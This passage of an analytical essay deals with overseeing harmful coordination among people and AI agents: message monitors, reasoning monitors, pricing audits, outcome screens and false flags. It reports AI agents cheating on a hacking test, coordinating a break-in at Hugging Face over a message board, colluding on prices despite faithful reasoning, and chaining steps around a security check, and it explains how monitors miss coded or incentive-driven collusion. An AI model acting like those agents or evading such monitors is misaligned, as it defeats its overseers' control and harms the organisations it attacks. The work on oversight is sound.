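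A reader replied to Krook's post that the user would almost certainly have to pay compensation in a civil case, and might be criminally liable for serious negligence. This is a good objection to the idea that nobody would be responsible. But a civil judgment does little good if the user has no money or can't be identified. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law was unclear.

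Wilful blindness also fits poorly when people delegate to an AI agent. A user who tells an agent to make money and never reads its records has not deliberately avoided a fact they believed was highly probable, and may never have thought about it. People who let software work unattended normally don't know what it does, without having to avoid learning too much as a human accomplice would.

Krook proposes strict liability, which doesn't require a guilty mind, for users and hired workers when a risk is common knowledge. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public, and deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards would become an offence. Krook rejects making AI agents legally responsible, partly because nobody knows how to punish one. Even if an agent were banned, someone could copy it or restart it under a new account.

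Strict liability for hired workers seems the weakest of these proposals. The threat of punishment deters people only if they can tell which jobs are dangerous, and a well-divided plan hides this from them. Strict liability would probably discourage honest people from taking errands without making it much harder to hire unwitting workers. Users and developers are better placed to prevent harm because they can limit what an agent may buy and require a person's approval before it hires anyone.

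## What a monitor that looks for communication would miss

A common way to oversee people and AI agents is to read what they write to each other and look for an agreement. The reader might be a detective with a warrant, a company's compliance team or another AI model. This method can miss a project split into innocent-looking jobs, because most of the messages don't mention the plan. It can also miss many of the other schemes, which needed no messages.

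### The traces that each case left

The table lists what an overseer could have found. "Messages" means messages among those who produced the harm, so a public offer doesn't count. "Unknown" means the public evidence doesn't settle the question. The table omits the Policy Analysis Market because it never opened.

| Case | Messages among participants | Public offer or price | Traceable payments | Unusual timing | Visible harm | Would reading messages have helped? |
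|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat tails in Hanoi | None needed | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Rat farms, live rats without tails | Little |
| Colombia's "false positives" | Yes, within units | Partly (the 2005 schedule was secret) | Yes | Rise after the rewards began | Deaths, with staged evidence | Yes, within a unit |
| Assassination Market website | Unknown | Yes | Bitcoin deposits | None known | No known killing | No killing to test it on |
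| Dortmund bus bombing | None known | Yes, option prices | Yes | Options bought before the attack | Yes | Little |
| Paris thermometer | Unknown | Yes | Bets on a public ledger | Jumps in the readings | Physical signs at the sensor | Unknown |
| Threats to Emanuel Fabian | Threats to him; unknown among bettors | Yes | Bets on a public ledger | After his article | Yes | Yes for the threats, unknown for an agreement |
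| Five-minute Bitcoin bets | Unknown | Yes | Bets yes, Bitcoin trades no | Last ten seconds | Favourites that lost | Unknown |
| Ukraine minerals vote | Unknown | Yes | Votes and bets on a public ledger | Unknown | A result that contradicted the facts | Unknown |
| Pricing programs in experiments | None | Yes | Ordinary sales | Matching price changes | High prices | Little |
| AI agents copying an accepted cheat | None needed | Yes, the acceptance rule | No money | Spread after an acceptance | Cheating code | Little |
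| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | More than 70,000 | Yes, the score | No money | Surge on July 11 | Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes |
| Killing of Kim Jong-nam | With the organisers | No | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Little, if the women told the truth |
| Arson in Leyton | Yes, along the chain | No | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Espionage using Claude | Instructions to each copy | No | Unknown | Several requests a second | Intrusions | Partly |

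Reading messages would have helped most where people or agents had to organise something together, and would have found little where each could respond alone to a public offer, as the rat hunters did. In four of the betting cases (the Paris thermometer, the threats to Fabian, the Bitcoin bets and the Ukraine vote), nobody outside knows whether the bettors or voters were in contact, so these cases don't prove that harm happens without messages.

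### When there are messages to read

OpenAI's agents left the fullest record. OpenAI reports that an internal team noticed some of the message-board activity around May 26, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. In early July, after agents had taken control of the storage system, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise how much the messages mattered.

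OpenAI has since extended the monitoring of its models' written reasoning to many more tests and training runs. It estimates that the current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI revised the monitor after learning what to look for. The alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and OpenAI now expects them to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

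Reading a large volume of messages is expensive. METR received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days to analyse the data. It also found that agents had exchanged some files and messages outside the board, though probably only a small share.

Message monitors did badly in a smaller experiment, reported in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026). The experiment used 50 simulated markets in which AI sellers could message each other. In some, two sellers shared a bonus but wrote nothing suspicious. In others, one told the other its intentions openly, used a private code, or did both. An AI monitor that read one seller's messages found no collusion in any market. Another, which read every seller's messages, flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion.

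Denamganaï's alternative is to watch how the partner reacts. The overseer rewords a message without changing its meaning, replays it to the partner, and repeats the test with an outsider in the partner's position. Only an agent that knows the code should react to the change of wording. With a code alone, rewording shifted the partner's choices by 59 percentage points more than the outsider's. Without a code, the difference was close to zero, even in markets where sellers colluded because of a shared bonus. The test therefore finds secret communication but misses harm that comes from incentives alone.

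An overseer can also read an AI agent's written reasoning. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models that set prices against one or two competitors, and compared their written reasoning with their behaviour. With three sellers, GPT-5's prices stayed above the competitive level even though it gave the most accurate account of which competitors influenced them.

Lee and Park conclude that reading the reasoning isn't enough by itself, and their results support this. The claim in the paper's subtitle that reading the reasoning "cannot detect" collusion is too strong, because the most collusive model accurately reported its intention to cooperate, and a regulator who read its reasoning would have had good grounds to investigate.

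### Reviewing the payment rule before launch

An exchange, an army or an AI developer can examine a reward before anyone can earn it. To check the participation condition, the reviewer needs to find out who could change the outcome or the reading that determines the payout, how much they could win, and what it would cost them.

Suppose tampering with a weather sensor would cost somebody $2,000, including the expected punishment, and raise the chance of winning a bet from 2% to 90%. Tampering is profitable only if the bet pays more than about $2,270. The exchange could limit each person's winnings on that contract to $2,000, or settle the contract using readings from several sensors. But the limit works only if the exchange knows which accounts belong to the same person.

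A review might also have prevented much of the trouble at OpenAI. According to METR, the creators of the hacking test estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. An agent given one of those programs could score only by cheating. OpenAI could have removed such tasks, or given agents credit for correctly reporting that a task was impossible. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) uses a mathematical model and finds that penalising only the cheating a monitor catches can favour hidden cheating, whereas withdrawing the reward for all cheating does not.

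This kind of review barely intrudes on privacy, because it examines a rule rather than the people who respond to it. It requires someone who understands how the result comes about, for example where the sensor is and who maintains it. Dai and colleagues note that American exchanges are already required to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", a duty the CFTC's staff restated in 2026.

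The best evidence that a better rule works is that the suspicious winnings nearly disappeared after Polymarket changed its Bitcoin contract. Polymarket made that change six months after launch, though, so it is weaker evidence that reviewers can think of a good rule in advance. Reviewers also can't control bets that people place on the same event elsewhere.

### Screening results and timing

An outcome screen is a statistical test that looks for harm or coordination in results and timing instead of in messages. It works best when it can separate acts that could decide the outcome from acts that couldn't. An ordinary Bitcoin trader has no special reason to trade more just before a five-minute bet closes, and even less reason to do so only when the bet is nearly tied. Dai and colleagues found a jump in trading just before the close, and it was largest in the nearly tied rounds.

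Governments have used similar screens for years to look for companies that rig bids for public contracts. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes one study in which screens trained on bids in one jurisdiction also worked in others. Another method can find a group of colluding companies even when the other bidders are honest. A flag in these systems starts a closer investigation but doesn't establish guilt.

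Screens for prediction markets are newer, and mostly look for traders with inside information. They are relevant here because somebody who plans to cause an event will often bet like somebody who has heard about it. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 Polymarket contracts from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each account's bets on each contract by five signals:

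- how large the bet was compared with other people's;
- how large it was compared with the same trader's other bets;
- how profitable it was;
- how soon before the event the trader placed it;
- how heavily the trader favoured one side.

The screen flagged 210,718 pairs of an account and a contract. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million more than the researchers would have expected. The win rate is high partly because profit is one of the five signals the screen uses to choose bets. Mitts and Ofir found that the rate was far above what chance would produce, but they acknowledge that some of the patterns may be coincidences. Mitts calls the method "just a statistical screen" in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*.

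The method requires every account's full trading history and the final result of each contract, according to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026). Nobody can calculate the profit on a bet until the bet settles, so the method is of limited use for stopping harm in progress. Another test looks for prices that drift towards the correct answer before the news comes out. This test could in principle run while trading is open, but it applies to only a small share of new contracts.

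*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) compares several of these screens and points out that no statistic can show what a trader knew. It also notes that none of the screens covers coordination across markets. This is a serious gap when looking for an incentive pool, because someone could bet on an election, a resignation and a share price that all depend on the same act.

The loss of privacy depends on who holds the trading records. On Polymarket anyone can read them, but they show account addresses without names. Once somebody links an address to a person, that person's whole betting history becomes public, including the innocent bets.

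### Testing whether prices fit competition

For pricing software, the overseer can check whether each price makes sense for a seller acting alone. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit based on regret, which is the extra profit a seller could have made by charging different prices if other sellers' prices had stayed the same. If a petrol station charges the high price and earns $1,000 on a day when the low price would have earned $1,500, its regret for that day is $500.

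A seller that competes will keep finding and taking such opportunities, so its average regret should shrink towards zero. The audit doesn't count the price war that a cut might start. A station that keeps its price high to avoid a price war therefore fails the audit, even if it never had any contact with the station across the road.

The formal definition is:

regret = maximum over σ of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

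Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the seller's price in round t, and uₜ(p) is the profit that a price p would have earned in that round. The rule σ replaces each price with another, such as "charge $60 whenever you charged $66". The regret is the average extra profit per round the seller would have earned by following the best such rule.

A simpler measure would compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, but a colluding seller can pass that test. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, with their prices converted to dollars, one seller can recognise customers who would pay at most $50 for either product. It charges them $30 and everyone else $66, the same as its competitor. No single price would have earned it more, but charging $60 every time it charged $66 would have, so the collusion is detectable under the full definition.

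The full definition also allows prices to move together for innocent reasons. Two hotels in a business district may both charge more on weekdays because more people want rooms then. If each charges what is best for itself on those days, neither has any regret and both pass.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, tried an improved version on two simulated sellers that used Q-learning. The first seller's cost was $10 and the second's was $20, and each customer valued each product at between $0 and $100. The competitive prices were $50 and $55, but the sellers usually settled on $60 and $65.

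At $60, the first seller sells to about 34% of customers and makes $50 on each sale, an average of $16.94 per customer. If it had charged $50 while its competitor stayed at $65, it would have sold to about 44% and made $40 on each sale, an average of $17.55. Its regret is therefore 61 cents per customer.

An auditor can't see what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge, and has to estimate it from other rounds. The improved audit uses the highest regret consistent with the records, which was about $1.20 per customer in this simulation. If the auditor's limit were 60 cents, the seller would fail the audit.

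But this depends on knowing the seller's costs. If the auditor believed the first seller's cost might be as high as $30, the estimated regret would fall to about 30 cents and the seller would pass, because $60 would be a good price for a seller with that cost. Nobody lied, since the program had the correct cost and set prices that would suit a seller with higher costs. A regulator would have to examine the company's accounts to rule out the higher cost.

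The audit requires a record of prices and sales in every round, preferably with the probability that the program gave to each possible price. Those records would reveal a lot about a company's strategy, but the audit doesn't require the program's source code, which companies are usually most anxious to protect. So far Hartline and colleagues have tested the audit only in simulations.

An honest seller with bad software would also fail. Hartline and colleagues accept this because programs that keep regret low already exist, so they think a regulator could fairly require every seller to pass. That would need a new rule, since American price-fixing law requires an agreement and high regret doesn't prove one.

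### Following the money and joining up records

Payments can connect people who never wrote to each other. According to Mitts and Ofir, six new Polymarket accounts bought contracts in the hours before the strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026, and together earned about $1.2 million from them. Without identity checks, the trading record can't show whether the accounts belonged to six people who knew the same secret, as it appears, or to one person, a possibility Sethi raises in *Trading on Violence*.

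Tracing payments requires an exchange, a bank or another company to know who is behind an account. This reduces the privacy of every customer, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. Tracing has worked at least once, when the Dortmund bomber's purchase of options helped investigators find him. Tracing can't help with AI agents that compete for a score, because no money moves, and it would reveal little about a courier who received an ordinary fee for an ordinary delivery.

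The necessary records often exist, but different organisations hold them. Polymarket's ledger shows who won each Bitcoin bet, and Binance knows who traded Bitcoin seconds earlier. Comparing the two could show that the same person placed the bets and made the trades, which would be much stronger evidence of manipulation than profits are.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the same problem for AI agents that belong to different companies. Each company can record what its own agents do, but an investigator can't follow a chain of events from one company to the next. The report proposes a shared system for identifying agents and a common log that reveals any later alteration. Each company would sign its entries so that it couldn't later deny having made them, though a signature wouldn't prove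 that an entry was true.

Companies may not volunteer their monitoring data, because collusion usually benefits the company whose agent takes part and harms its customers. Reid and colleagues therefore propose that shared marketplaces require companies to hand over this data. They don't report a trial of the whole system they propose.

Pooling information matters most when somebody has split a harmful project into tasks. OpenAI describes a long-running model whose individual steps looked acceptable but together worked around a security check. OpenAI now reviews whole sequences of actions, which it can do because it has the full record. Anthropic could see only the part of the 2025 espionage campaign that went through its own service. If an organiser uses three AI companies and a website for hiring people, each of the four sees only part of the project.

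Joining those fragments would put a lot of information about ordinary customers in one place, where employees could misuse it and thieves could steal it. Pooling competitors' records could also help them raise prices, which is the harm the pool was supposed to detect. According to the Justice Department, competing landlords helped each other raise rents by giving their private data to RealPage. The pooled records would therefore have to go to an overseer who doesn't pass them on to the competitors.

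### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 bets, of which 100 (1%) are harmful. The screen catches 80% of the harmful bets and wrongly flags 5% of the others. That gives 80 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about 14% of the flags are correct. If each flag takes an investigator a day to check, finding one harmful bet takes about seven days of work.

The screen is still useful, because a flagged bet is 14 times as likely to be harmful as a random bet. But a regulator who froze every flagged account would freeze six innocent accounts for each guilty one.

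This may already be happening on a large scale. Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 combinations, an average of more than four for each of the nearly 50,000 accounts in their data. The average trader is very unlikely to have had inside information four times in two years.

A regulator can get a larger share of its flags right by screening only where the incentive to cause harm is strong. If 10% of the screened bets were harmful instead of 1%, about 64% of the flags would be right. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would also help, making about 62% of the flags right even with only 1% of bets harmful.

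A second test could also help. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 72% of the bets flagged by both tests would be harmful, but requiring both flags would miss 36 of the 100 harmful bets. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a person who bets large sums at the last minute for innocent reasons will look odd on several tests.

Innocent people also tend to look suspicious at the same time. When news breaks, hundreds of traders may buy the same contract within a minute, so a screen for coordinated trading could go weeks without a false alarm and then produce hundreds in an hour. Somebody who saw only the flags would think they were looking at a large conspiracy.

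Some traders place similar bets because they copy each other. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports that high-volume traders and automated accounts follow the bets of likely insiders on military contracts. One person with a secret can therefore lead many people who don't know it to bet the same way. The timing of their bets would look nearly as suspicious as the insider's.

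AI agents could make this more common. Reid and colleagues imagine many shopping agents that each look for the cheapest energy supplier. When one supplier lowers its price slightly, they all switch to it at once. If the sudden demand leads it to raise its price, they all leave together. Each agent is doing its job, and none needs to know that the others exist. Agents built on the same model would probably act even more alike, as Anthropic's naming experiment suggests.

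### The case for reading messages anyway

Most of the worst harm in these cases did involve communication. Colombian soldiers had to arrange their killings, and the men who burned the warehouse in Leyton had to recruit each other. At OpenAI, most of the agents joined the attack only after one of them had posted a way to read private files. A public reward can give many people the same motive, but if a scheme needs them to do different things, they will usually have to exchange messages to divide up the jobs and decide what to do when the plan goes wrong.

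The known cases may exaggerate how often participants communicate. Investigators often look for messages, so they are more likely to discover the schemes that have them. Nobody knows how many people have separately tampered with a result without being noticed.

Messages also provide evidence of what people knew and intended, which an outcome screen can't. A court can't convict someone merely for winning an unlikely bet. A message in which the winner offers to warm a thermometer would make the case much stronger, and it may also clear others who won the same bet by luck.

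Monitoring AI agents invades privacy less than monitoring people does. A company that runs its own agents can read everything they write without intruding on a private conversation, although the text may contain customers' information. However, Reid and colleagues warn that developers shouldn't train agents to avoid setting off the monitor, because this could lead the agents to collude in ways it can't detect.

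The two kinds of evidence can also work together. Unusual behaviour, rather than a message, set off OpenAI's alert of June 27, when agents scanned its internal network. The alert led staff to the message board, where they had a chance to learn what the agents were trying to do.
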